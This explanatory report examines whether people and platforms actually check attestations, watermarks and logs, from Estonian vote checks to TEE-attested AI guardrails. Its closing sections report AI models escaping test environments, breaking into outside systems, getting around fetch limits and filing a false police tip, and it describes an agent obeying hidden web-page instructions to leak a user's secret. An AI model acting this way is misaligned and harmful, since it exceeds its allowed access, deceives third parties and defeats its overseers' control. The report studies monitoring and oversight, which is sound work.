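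Estonia has recorded voters' checks across whole elections. Its citizens can vote online and then use a phone to see whether their vote arrived intact. *E-voting in Estonia* (2016) describes the process. The voter's computer encrypts the vote using a random number and sends it to the election server. Within 30 minutes, the voter can use a phone app to fetch the encrypted vote, work out from the random number which candidate it is for, and display the name. Malicious software on the computer could change a vote, but it could not easily change what a separate phone displays. The app would not detect a dishonest server that stored one vote and sent the phone another.

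Voters used the check for 3.4% of online votes in 2013, when Estonia first offered it. *I-voting*, from the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA), reports that nearly 10% of online voters used it in the 2024 European Parliament election, the highest share up to then. RIA's *Situation in cyberspace* (2025) reports that more than 270,800 people, or 45.6% of all voters, voted online in the October 2025 local elections. At the 2024 rate, about 27,000 of them would have used the check.

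A 10% checking rate can protect well against a large attack. If malicious software changed 50 votes and each affected voter independently had a 10% chance of checking, the chance that at least one would check would be 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. At the 2013 rate, it would have been about 82%.

But the records show only how many people used the app, not how many would have noticed a wrong name. In the mock election, about one in six of those who looked at their ballots reported the error. If the same were true in Estonia, the chance that at least one of the 50 voters would report a changed vote would drop to about 57%. The true figure is probably higher, because an Estonian voter has only one name to check and has made some effort to see it. Measuring it would require showing some voters the wrong name, which an election authority can hardly do in a real election.

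In the laboratory, Bernhard and colleagues controlled both the fault and the instructions, so they could attribute the rise in reports to their changes. However, each group had only a few dozen people, and nothing was at stake. The Estonian figure comes from a real election, but the rise since 2013 is harder to explain because the voters, their phones and the publicity around the check also changed. *UC Modelling and Security Analysis of the Estonian IVXV Internet Voting System* (2021) analyses Estonia's system together with its voters' habits, because careless voters can undermine the security of a well-designed system.

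An online election in the Australian state of New South Wales shows that a count of checks can mislead. People who voted through the online system, iVote, could phone a separate verification service and hear their vote read back. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) quotes the electoral commission's statement that 1.7% of iVote users had done so and that "none of them identified any anomalies with their vote". More than a year later, it emerged that 10% of the attempts had failed to retrieve any vote. The commission had not treated these failures as a warning. If the same share of all 280,000 online votes had gone missing, it could have changed the result for at least one seat.

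### Comparing encryption keys in messaging apps

Apps such as WhatsApp encrypt messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. The company's server sends each phone its contacts' encryption keys, so a hacker who controls the server, or a dishonest company, could substitute a different key and read the messages. To rule this out, two users can compare a code derived from their keys, for example by scanning it from each other's screens. Researchers call this comparison the authentication ceremony.

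*Is that you, Alice?* tested whether 36 pairs of people could find and complete the ceremony in WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. In the first phase, the researchers told participants about possible threats to their messages. In the second, they also explained why the ceremony mattered, and the average success rate rose. Knowing about the threats helped participants less than knowing which action would address them. Similarly, in the mock election, a general reminder before voting had little effect, while a specific question at the scanner, with a slate to compare against, had a much larger effect.

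The messaging study measured whether people completed the comparison. To catch a real attack, they would also have to notice that the codes differed and stop trusting the conversation. In the ballot experiment, the fault was present every time, so the researchers could count how many people caught it.

*Action Needed: Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal* cites an average of about 11 minutes for users to find and complete the ceremony, even with instruction. Its researchers considered this far too long, so they changed the messaging app Signal to prompt users to compare keys and made the comparison simpler. At 11 minutes per contact, someone with 50 contacts would need more than nine hours to check them all, though people would presumably get faster with practice.

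## Attestations from phones, AI chips and media files

People take minutes to compare codes by hand, while software can check a signed statement in milliseconds. Engineers have therefore built attestations into phones, processors and media files, so that one program produces the evidence and another checks it without involving the user. Researchers find out whether the second program actually checks the evidence by reading its code or by giving it marked files and observing the output.

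### Attestations in Android apps

A bank may want to know whether somebody has altered its app or the operating system of the phone running it. The app can't reliably report this, because whoever made the changes could also have altered the report. In 2017, Google introduced a service to solve this problem, SafetyNet Attestation. The app requested a check from a separate Google component on the phone, Google's servers returned a signed statement, and the app forwarded the statement to the bank's server. The bank's server had to verify the statement and decide whether to continue.

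Ibrahim, Imran and Bianchi (2021), in *SafetyNOT*, searched the code of 163,773 popular Android apps for traces of this service. They ran the candidates on a phone for about ten seconds each and found 62 that requested an attestation. They examined those by hand and found that none used the service fully correctly. The table lists the mistakes, and an app can appear in several rows.

| Mistake | Apps, out of 62 |
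|---|---|
| The app judged the result on the phone | 32 |
| The app did not handle errors | 20 |
| The app requested an attestation only when the user first opened it | 14 |
| The app, not the server, chose the one-time number that prevents replays | 11 |
| The server left out at least one check | 11 |
| The app sent the server only part of the attestation | 4 |
| The app used an invalid access key | 2 |
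| The app relied on a Google server meant only for testing | 1 |

The most common mistake is to have the app check its own attestation, which defeats the purpose of the service because the app may have been tampered with. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that some developers copied the mistake from sample apps, including Google's own. Ten of the 62 apps, all for restaurants, got the mistake from a shared library. The library's maker had no access to the restaurants' servers, so it could only supply code that ran on the phone.

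The two apps with invalid access keys were PayPal's, with more than 100 million downloads, and DigiLocker, with more than 10 million. Every attestation request they made returned an error. If either app had required a valid attestation, it would not have worked for anyone, and its developers would surely have noticed.

The researchers also tested the server of TextNow, a messaging app, by changing one part of the attestation at a time. The server rejected a wrong one-time number and a damaged signature. But it accepted an attestation from a modified copy of the app, because it did not check whose key had signed the app.

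The count of 62 apps is probably too low because the automated test could not log in. It would have missed a banking app that requests an attestation only at login or before a payment. None of the 62 apps was fully correct, but that result counts minor mistakes as well as much more serious ones. Still, the researchers got past the check in 16 of the 19 apps in one group. Five other apps requested attestations but did not use the results to detect tampering.

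### A service that stopped answering

In 2022, Google introduced Play Integrity to replace SafetyNet, which it shut down completely in January 2025. Three months later, for *AttestLens*, MacDonald and Herwig (2026) downloaded 125,421 apps from a research archive and searched them for text that reveals use of either service. About 90% of the apps referenced neither.

| Category | Apps | Reference either service | Of those, reference only SafetyNet |
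|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 69,312 | 13% | 30.3% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 10% | 75.8% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,371 | 9% | 77.3% |
| Government | 814 | 13% | 84.6% |
| Games | 20,000 | 5% | 75.0% |
| Random sample | 20,000 | 9% | 78.3% |

The shutdown tested whether apps relied on SafetyNet. From January 2025, the service could not give any phone a valid attestation, so an app that required one would have locked out all its users. In April, 1,005 banking apps still referenced only SafetyNet, and a bank would be unlikely to leave its customers locked out for three months. MacDonald and Herwig infer that these apps either did not use SafetyNet to protect anything essential or allowed access without an attestation once the service stopped working.

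This inference is weaker for neglected apps. The archive's newest copy of an app could date from as early as 2017, and more than half of the government apps had gone over two and a half years without an update. Some apps may have stopped working in January without anyone repairing them, or their developers may have abandoned them long before. Running the apps would show which ones still let users in.

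Reading code has other limits too. An app can contain code that it never runs, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that the word "safetynet" also appears in apps that use unrelated Google functions. MacDonald and Herwig tested their search terms on sample apps but acknowledge that some apps they counted may never request an attestation. About 10% of apps in the 2025 collection referenced an attestation service, whereas only 0.04% of those in the 2021 study requested an attestation within ten seconds of opening. The years and samples differ, but much of the gap probably reflects the difference between containing code and running it. Neither reading an app's code nor running the app reveals the code on a bank's server, where the decisive check should take place.

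An attestation may also protect someone other than the app's developer. MacDonald and Herwig looked more closely at 7,323 apps that contained Google's Play Integrity library. They found no code that called the library in 1,042 of these apps. In 2,393, only components from other companies contained Play Integrity code. Many of these components were Google's own tools for logging in or blocking bots, which mainly use attestations to protect Google's servers. Google is the relying party in such cases, even if the app belongs to a bank.

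In response to the shutdown, only nine government apps moved from SafetyNet to its replacement, Play Integrity. Seven removed their SafetyNet code, and ninety kept it without adding the replacement. The researchers wrote to the developers of more than 110 apps, mostly government ones, that appeared to have security problems, and fewer than 5% replied.

### How a chip attests an AI program

People who use an AI model over the internet can't see which model answers them or whether the provider has applied the safety filters it advertises. A trusted execution environment can provide evidence about both. It is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner can't normally read or change what runs inside. When a program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement. It can then use a key that should never leave the chip to sign a document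 containing the measurement and any data the program adds.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used this method to prove that a safety filter had handled an AI agent's replies. They put the filter in a public program, which loaded the developer's private agent and controlled everything that went in or out. For each question *x* and reply *r*, the program added *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*) to the signed document. The user must make the three checks that Bicakci lists for such attestations: signature, reference value and freshness. The signature must trace back to the company that runs or makes the hardware. The reference value is the hash that the user, or someone the user trusts, has computed from the public program. In the freshness check, *d* replaces a one-time number. It must match the question the user just asked and the reply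 they just received, so the developer can't reuse a document from an earlier conversation.

The researchers tested the checks with planted faults. The measurement detected a changed line of filter code in all 10 trials, the signature check detected a changed byte in the document in all 100 trials, and the comparison with *d* detected an altered reply in all 100. Checking a document took the user's computer about 5 milliseconds, while the agent took more than two seconds to write a reply.

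A document that passes all three checks shows that the filter ran, but the reply may still be unsafe. In the same study, the content filter caught only 54% of unsafe material. Jin, Duan and colleagues warn developers not to advertise such a document as proof of safety, and add that a dishonest developer could study the public filter to find ways around it.

The signature check also depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts signing keys from current processors using equipment that costs less than $1,000. Someone with such a key could forge attestations that pass every check. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so Imamura recommends that a neutral company host it, rather than the developer whose claims are in question.

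### Safety tests inside protected hardware

AI companies generally want to keep their models secret, and auditors want to keep their test questions secret so that companies can't train their models on the answers. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way for both to contribute encrypted files to a test without revealing them to each other. It has three steps:

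1. If the model is too large for the protected environment, a program inside one makes a compressed version and attests which model it came from.
2. The auditor's program tests the model. The environment publishes the score in a transparency log, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.
3. Customers use the model in another protected environment, which compares the model's hash with the audited one and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the model, the question, the reply and the audit score.

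Customers can't tell from an ordinary test report whether they are using the model that the auditor tested. The third step addresses this problem, and it is also the basis for the comparison to software that fails closed. But the customer's software still has to check the environment's attestation. Otherwise, a provider could run a different model on an ordinary server and claim to be following the procedure.

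Schnabl and colleagues tried the method on a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model, with 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. It was slow and expensive because the protected environment used ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips that usually run AI models. Producing 100,000 tokens, or pieces of words, cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. Speed fell from 202 tokens a second to fewer than two. The researchers expect that graphics chips with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

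Compression also affected the results. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model got 51.4% of questions right in the protected environment, while the uncompressed model got 58.9% on the graphics chip. The design lets a company audit the compressed version and offer customers the full one. The attestations would show how the two are related, but the published score would not exactly match that of the model customers use.

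### Reference values for secret models

To check a measurement, the relying party needs a reference value from a source it trusts. If a program's source code is public, anyone may be able to build it and compute its hash. If only the finished program is public, they can hash that. Outsiders can't do this with a secret program or model, so the developer has to give them the reference value. As Imamura points out, a match then shows only that something with this hash is running. If the developer put a backdoor in the program before computing the hash, every check will still succeed.

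Imamura's proposal, published in October 2026, uses two public programs that run in protected environments. The first, a builder, turns the secret source code into a finished program and issues a certificate attesting the hashes of both. The second, an auditor, checks the same source code and issues a certificate attesting its hash and the audit results. The customer then checks that the running program's hash matches the one in the builder's certificate, and that both certificates give the same hashes for the source code and the build settings. Customers can trust the certificates without seeing the secret code because the builder and auditor are public, so anyone can compute reference values for them.

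An AI model needs no builder, because the auditor can test the finished file of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An open-source server loads the weights, computes their hash and includes the hash in its attestation. The customer looks for the same hash in the auditor's certificate, which might also contain the model's score on a test of how well it resists malicious instructions.

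Developers could still choose which certificates to show. If a faulty program has a 30% chance of passing any one audit, a developer who runs ten independent audits has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of passing at least one. Imamura therefore advises relying parties to specify in advance which audits they require.

So far, Imamura has built only the part that issues certificates and used it to run a simple security scan on Python programs. The prototype did not cover the customer's checks or test an AI model.

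### AI services that offer attestations

Some companies already offer AI services in protected environments, mainly to keep customers' data private. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) names Microsoft's Azure cloud service and reports similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 methods for monitoring or controlling AI models in use, including attestation. It found that 15 already had a technical basis in commercial products, but that this readiness depends on the company running the model to cooperate. It found none of the methods adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself.

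Nobody appears to have published counts of how many customers verify the attestations from these services. A provider that attaches an attestation to every reply knows how many it sent, but not how many anyone checked. Jin, Duan and colleagues also built a chatbot for the messaging app Telegram that supplies an attestation only when a user requests one. Its operator could count the requests to get an upper limit on how many users check. The researchers expect most casual users to rely on the community's judgement of a filter rather than evaluate it themselves.

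Some designs depend on users checking records. Shiina and colleagues built a system that lets an AI agent send a user's data outside the protected environment only after recording what it is sending, to whom and why. In a demonstration, a user told an agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained hidden instructions to send the secret to another website. The agent obeyed and replied with only the opening hours. The user could have discovered the leak by reading the record, but nothing in the conversation would have prompted them to look.

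The system also guards against a provider that keeps two logs and shows the user the wrong one. Both logs could run the correct software and pass an ordinary attestation check, so the user's software must check that it is reading the log the agent writes to. Recording the data added about 0.4% to the time an agent took to finish its tasks.

Shiina and colleagues assume that providers will avoid misconduct that users could detect. The inspection game suggests that this holds only while providers expect somebody to check. If a provider learned that almost no users verified attestations or read their records, the deterrent would weaken even though the technology still worked.

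### Marks on AI-generated images and videos

Many AI tools now mark the images and videos they produce. The best-known standard, Content Credentials from the industry group C2PA, attaches signed information to a file, such as which company's AI system made it. Some tools also add an invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, to the picture itself. When someone posts a marked file on social media, the platform can read the mark and show viewers a label. The platform is then the verifier, and viewers rely on its label.

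*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that Content Credentials describe a file's history and do not prove that its content is true. A user can also remove the signed information before posting the file. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that a platform could deter this only by treating unmarked files as suspicious, which would require genuine photographs to be marked too. Platforms that treat unmarked files as ordinary fail open, meaning that they accept a file even when its provenance information is missing.

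Platforms are easier to test than most relying parties, because a platform that reads a valid mark and acts on it should show a label. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported that Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube had labelled only 169 (33%) of 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own AI tools.

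For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted a video from OpenAI's Sora on eight platforms after confirming that it had Content Credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to see. All eight platforms removed the Content Credentials from the file, so viewers could not check for themselves.

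A missing label does not prove that the platform ignored the mark. Andy Parsons, who works on Content Credentials at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. In those cases the platform checked the mark, but viewers did not benefit.

### More recent tests

In a second audit, published in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 files made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools. The toolmakers were responsible for part of the remaining problem, since Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to files from its own AI website.

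In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) report a smaller test with a wider range of tools, carried out on 21 September 2026. They used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, then posted them on four platforms. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test, March 2026 | Labelled in Rijsbosch and colleagues' test, September 2026 |
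|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

The two tests used different files, so the table is only a rough guide to progress. The rates are also imprecise because there were so few uploads. YouTube labelled five out of eight, which is consistent with a true rate between about 24% and 91%. All the files were AI-generated, so neither test measured how often platforms wrongly label genuine recordings.

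Missing marks explain only a small part of the shortfall. Of the 17 files in the September test, 15 carried machine-readable marks, and platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads of those 15 files, or 65%. Platforms also treated the same files differently. OpenAI's image and video each carried several kinds of mark, and Instagram and X labelled both, but TikTok labelled neither and YouTube did not label the video. Every platform labelled everything from Google's Gemini. The main problem was therefore that platforms had not built checks for every tool's marks, or had not acted on the results.

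Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts and found that platforms had removed most of the original marks, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own detection tools could still find. If someone downloads such a video and posts it elsewhere, the next platform has less evidence to check. Only TikTok consistently added its own mark to the files it had labelled.

The researchers also collected 10,722 public posts, mostly by searching for topics such as war, floods and elections. They examined 500 by hand to judge whether each showed a realistic but artificial scene that could mislead viewers. The posts that did had a median of 160,000 views, and the platform had labeled only 33% of them. This rate is lower than in the upload test, perhaps because many of the posts had lost their marks or never had any. It is also less certain, because even experienced reviewers sometimes disagreed about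 which posts were artificial.

### Legal duties to mark and to check

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers of generative AI systems must put machine-readable marks on their output, and anyone who uses such a system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. These duties began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

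Article 50 makes marking compulsory but does not require social media platforms to read the marks. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce serious risks to society. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as a possible measure, and official guidance encourages them. Platforms may choose other measures, however, so checking the marks is optional. In the September test, most AI tools were already marking their files, ahead of the December deadline, but platforms missed about a third of the marked uploads.

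Regulators and researchers also have trouble finding out how platforms label posts. Large platforms must report their moderation decisions to a public EU database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to count labelling decisions there. The data that platforms give researchers doesn't show which posts have labels either, so the team had to collect that information from the platforms' public pages and apps.

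According to the California Legislature's summary of an earlier version of the state's law, AI providers with more than a million monthly users have also had to offer a free tool for detecting their own systems' output since 2 August 2026. Gonzalez (2026), in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools*, reported that some of these tools were missing when the requirement began. On 12 August, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of them.

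California has since extended the law to smaller providers. A new act, signed on 30 September with immediate effect, removed the million-user threshold and rewrote the rules on detection and marks, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

California has also gone further than the EU by requiring large platforms to detect provenance data in the files they distribute and disclose it to users. The requirement comes from a 2025 amendment and takes effect on 1 January 2027. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* lists a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation.

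## Incidents in which logs existed and nobody read them

The obvious time for a platform to check the mark on a video is when a user uploads it, but logs have no equivalent, so somebody has to decide when to read them and what to look for. Outsiders usually learn that nobody read the logs only after something has gone wrong and the organisation involved publishes an account of the incident.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

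The numerical address 1.1.1.1 belongs to Cloudflare's public resolver, which looks up website addresses for millions of devices. Some devices encrypt these lookups and first check the resolver's certificate. They can't look up a name before they reach a resolver, so the certificate has to contain the numerical address.

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said it had been testing its own systems and entered the addresses incorrectly. Public transparency logs recorded the certificates, and anyone who opened an entry could have seen that something was odd. One certificate named a fictional company, TEST D.D., as the holder, and most of the domain names listed alongside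 1.1.1.1 were unregistered.

Fina revoked five of the certificates within 33 minutes and four more after about three to six weeks. The other three were still valid when outsiders reported the problem in September 2025, and one had been valid for more than 100 days. Cloudflare runs its own transparency logs and a monitor that warns customers about unexpected certificates for their domains, but it had not noticed any of the twelve.

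To impersonate the resolver, an attacker would have needed the private key for one of the certificates, a victim whose software trusted Fina, and a way to intercept the victim's traffic. Microsoft's list of trusted authorities included Fina, but those of Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla did not. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack, but says it cannot reliably detect interception between a user and the resolver. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

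Someone posted about the certificates on the forum Hacker News on 1 September. Cloudflare received a report through its programme for security researchers on 2 September and another early the next day, and misclassified both. An email to a public mailing list about certificate transparency finally reached the responsible team at 10:59 on 3 September, 30 hours after the first direct report. The team replied within 34 minutes and declared an incident at 12:08. Fifteen minutes later, it had a list of nine of the twelve certificates. The earliest evidence had been public for 18 months.

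### Why the monitor raised no alarm

Cloudflare writes that it "failed three times". First, its monitor sent alerts about certificates for domain names but not for IP addresses. Second, even if the monitor had sent those alerts, Cloudflare lacked filters good enough to pick out a suspicious certificate from the huge number it orders legitimately, and its staff could not keep up by hand. Third, it had not turned on alerts for all its own domains because they were so noisy.

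The first failure is an ordinary gap in coverage, which a planted-fault test using a harmless certificate for an IP address would have revealed. The other two are harder to fix because they come from the volume of genuine entries. A monitor that works as designed is still useless if its owner has stopped paying attention to it.

Luck also played a part in the discovery. Major browsers reject certificates that are missing from the public logs, but most programs that make encrypted lookups do not, so the certificates would have worked against those programs even if Fina had not logged them. Cloudflare has proposed that these programs require logging too.

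### Alerts that customers stopped reading

Cloudflare's customers also received too many irrelevant alerts. In *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, Yang and Nakarikanti describe how the company changed its alerts in 2026. The service began in 2019 and now covers more than 650,000 domains. Before the change, it sent an email whenever a new certificate for a customer's domain appeared in a log. Cloudflare had ordered most of those certificates for the customer, and a single certificate could renew as often as six times a year. One customer who turned off the alerts wrote, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end."

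A company with 100 domains and one such certificate for each would have received up to 600 routine alerts a year. Over ten years, the email about a single wrongly issued certificate would have been one among up to 6,000. Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen key, but they also make the logs harder to read, because each renewal adds more alerts. Browser makers and certificate authorities have agreed to cut the maximum lifetime to 47 days by 2029, which means about eight renewals a year.

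Cloudflare fixed this by giving the monitor a reference value. Cloudflare creates a new pair of keys for each certificate it orders, and it now stores a hash of the public key before placing the order. When a certificate appears in a log, the monitor hashes the certificate's public key and emails the customer only if the result doesn't match a stored hash.

Finding a suitable value took some work, because an authority logs each certificate twice, first as a draft and then in its final form. The monitor already had a fingerprint that linked the two entries, but the ordering system never received the draft and could calculate the fingerprint only once the final certificate arrived. By then, the alert about the draft might already have gone out. The public key stays the same throughout the process.

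Only someone who knows which certificates are legitimate can filter alerts this way. Cloudflare has no record of the keys for certificates that customers obtain elsewhere and upload, so those still cause alerts. Fewer emails should make people more likely to read each one, but the number sent measures only how many alerts were available to read. A customer could measure whether its staff notice and respond by ordering a certificate for its own domain from an authority it doesn't normally use and timing how long they take to ask about it.

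### Monitors that miss certificates

A domain owner who reads every alert still depends on the monitor to find every certificate. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin et al., 2019) compared data from 88 public logs with what five monitoring services returned for 6,000 popular websites, which had about three million certificates in total. None of the services could guarantee a complete set of certificates for a domain, and for some domains even the combined results of all five were probably incomplete.

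Owners can read the logs themselves, but the researchers concluded that this was impractical. Even the smallest set of logs that an owner would have to follow grew by an average of five million records, or about 28 gigabytes, a day. The services have changed since 2019 and the figures are out of date, but owners still depend on such services. During the 1.1.1.1 incident, Cloudflare's staff searched for certificates with crt.sh, a tool run by another company, Sectigo.

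The log in these cases is public and nobody has tampered with it, but an owner who searches for a forged certificate may get no result. Using more than one monitor reduces the risk, as long as the monitors don't all miss the same entries.

### Evidence in the logs of companies that were hacked

In its early annual reports on data breaches, Verizon tried to measure how often organisations overlook evidence in their logs. The 2008 edition covered more than 500 investigations from the previous four years. In 82% of cases, according to the investigators, the victim already had information that could have revealed the breach if it had monitored its systems more diligently. The 2010 edition, produced with the US Secret Service, reported that 86% of victims had evidence in their logs, but that reviewing logs had led to the discovery of fewer than 5% of breaches.

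These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because few companies then had software that searched their logs automatically, and many attackers stole payment card details from shops and restaurants with no security staff. The figures also reflect hindsight, since an investigator who knows which night a theft took place can find the relevant line in a log much more easily than an employee who sees a million lines and has no reason to suspect any of them.

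The figures also leave out successes. A company that notices an intruder in its logs on the first day and locks them out may never need an outside investigator. Suppose intruders enter 1,000 companies and log review stops 600 of them before they steal anything. The other 400 steal data, and log review uncovers 20 of those thefts. Investigators who see only the 400 would report that log review finds 5% of breaches, although it caught 62% of all the intruders. Organisations' accounts of what they overlooked, including Cloudflare's, have the same bias, because logs that somebody read in time don't lead to such accounts. Incident reports can therefore show how a failure happened but not how common it is.

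A recent equivalent of Verizon's 2008 count is hard to find. *M-Trends 2025*, from the Google-owned security company Mandiant, reports that 57% of victims in the company's 2024 investigations first learned of the intrusion from someone outside, including attackers who sent ransom notes. In Verizon's report, third parties had discovered about three quarters of breaches. The two companies investigated different kinds of victim, so the fall is only weak evidence of progress. Mandiant's figure also doesn't show how many of the 57% had evidence of the intrusion in their logs, which is the part of Verizon's count that matters most here.

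### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

AI companies keep detailed logs, often called transcripts, of what their models do. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its models had contacted the police and that the company had not noticed for more than two months.

On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the message sent through the site's tip form, in which the model claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything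 destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

At least two organisations had a record of Claude's false tip. Anthropic could quote the message and the model's instructions, so it evidently had a log of the task. The police had the tip, but it had been marked as spam and nobody had forwarded it to detectives. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it.

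Each record was of limited use without the other. A police officer who opened the spam folder would have seen a vague tip, and nothing in the quoted text suggested that a machine had written it. Anthropic's staff had the context to recognise the problem, but they would have had to find this task among a vast number of others. Nobody outside the company could search its transcripts, unlike the public logs, which anyone could have searched for 1.1.1.1.

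Anthropic told the police that it had discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It notified them on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". A spam filter prevented any harm to the investigation, but it was not meant to catch messages from AI models. The police did not explain why it had flagged this one.

### What prompted Anthropic to look

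The search that led to the tip began after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that this disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 logged test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems, and disclosed them on 30 July.

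That review was incomplete. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts so that it could disclose any incidents quickly, but the agent missed a set of them. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth break-in, from January.

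Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per transcript, that review would have taken people about 153,000 hours, or roughly 77 years of full-time work for one person. The only alternative to automated reading was for people to read a small sample.

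The wider search found the four known break-ins again and no others as serious. Finding known cases is a reasonable test of a search, but this test had only four. Even if they were independent, finding all four would rule out only miss rates above roughly 53%, with 95% confidence. They were not independent, because all four happened in tests built by the same partner, with the same setup mistake. The search could have been good at finding break-ins in that situation and worse at finding them in others.

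Anthropic published those results on 9 September, almost three weeks before it discovered the false tip. The search had been for break-ins, and filling in a public form is not a break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other milder cases. Claude had also used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on the pages it could fetch. The company says the effects were minimal. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian news report on the disclosure, adds that a review of the models' activity that began in July uncovered the cases.

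A log can therefore remain effectively unread even after it has been searched for something else. This is also a reason to be cautious about the cases Anthropic has published, because they are the ones that matched what it had thought to look for by October.

The company has also tried to shorten the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when models try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. This turns part of the log review into a check that can fail closed. The classifier might not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, however, because that task involved visiting real web pages and the model's internet access was expected. Anthropic addressed that risk more bluntly in October by turning off live internet access for all its internal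 evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Three articles set out the main duties:

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developers, through the system's design | Make the system able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
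| 19 | Providers, meaning the companies that develop the system or sell it under their name | Keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, meaning the organisations that use the system | Keep the logs they control for at least six months, and monitor how the system operates |

The logs must cover events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act specifically requires systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, to record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

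These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

None of the three articles explicitly requires anyone to read the logs. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and report serious incidents, but they could do much of this by watching the system's output. Article 72 comes closer, because it requires providers to collect and analyse data about how their systems perform after sale. Authorities can demand access to the logs under Article 21, but they need a reason.

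Providers could close part of this gap. The Act requires them to explain in their instructions, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. If providers also used the instructions to require a named member of staff to review certain entries every week, a deployer that never opened the log would breach Article 26 by not following them.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. Anthropic's January break-in came to light in August, by which time a company that kept its logs for only the minimum period could already have deleted the evidence. The first certificate for 1.1.1.1 went unnoticed for 18 months. The Act's logging duties would probably not have applied to the Philadelphia case, because filling in example forms on web pages is not one of the Act's high-risk uses.

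### Why a log can be valid and incomplete

Someone who reads a log can check that each entry is genuine. A common method is to sign every entry and include in it a hash of the previous entry. If anyone later changes or removes entry 5, the hash stored in entry 6 will no longer match the entry before it, and a verifier can detect the mismatch.

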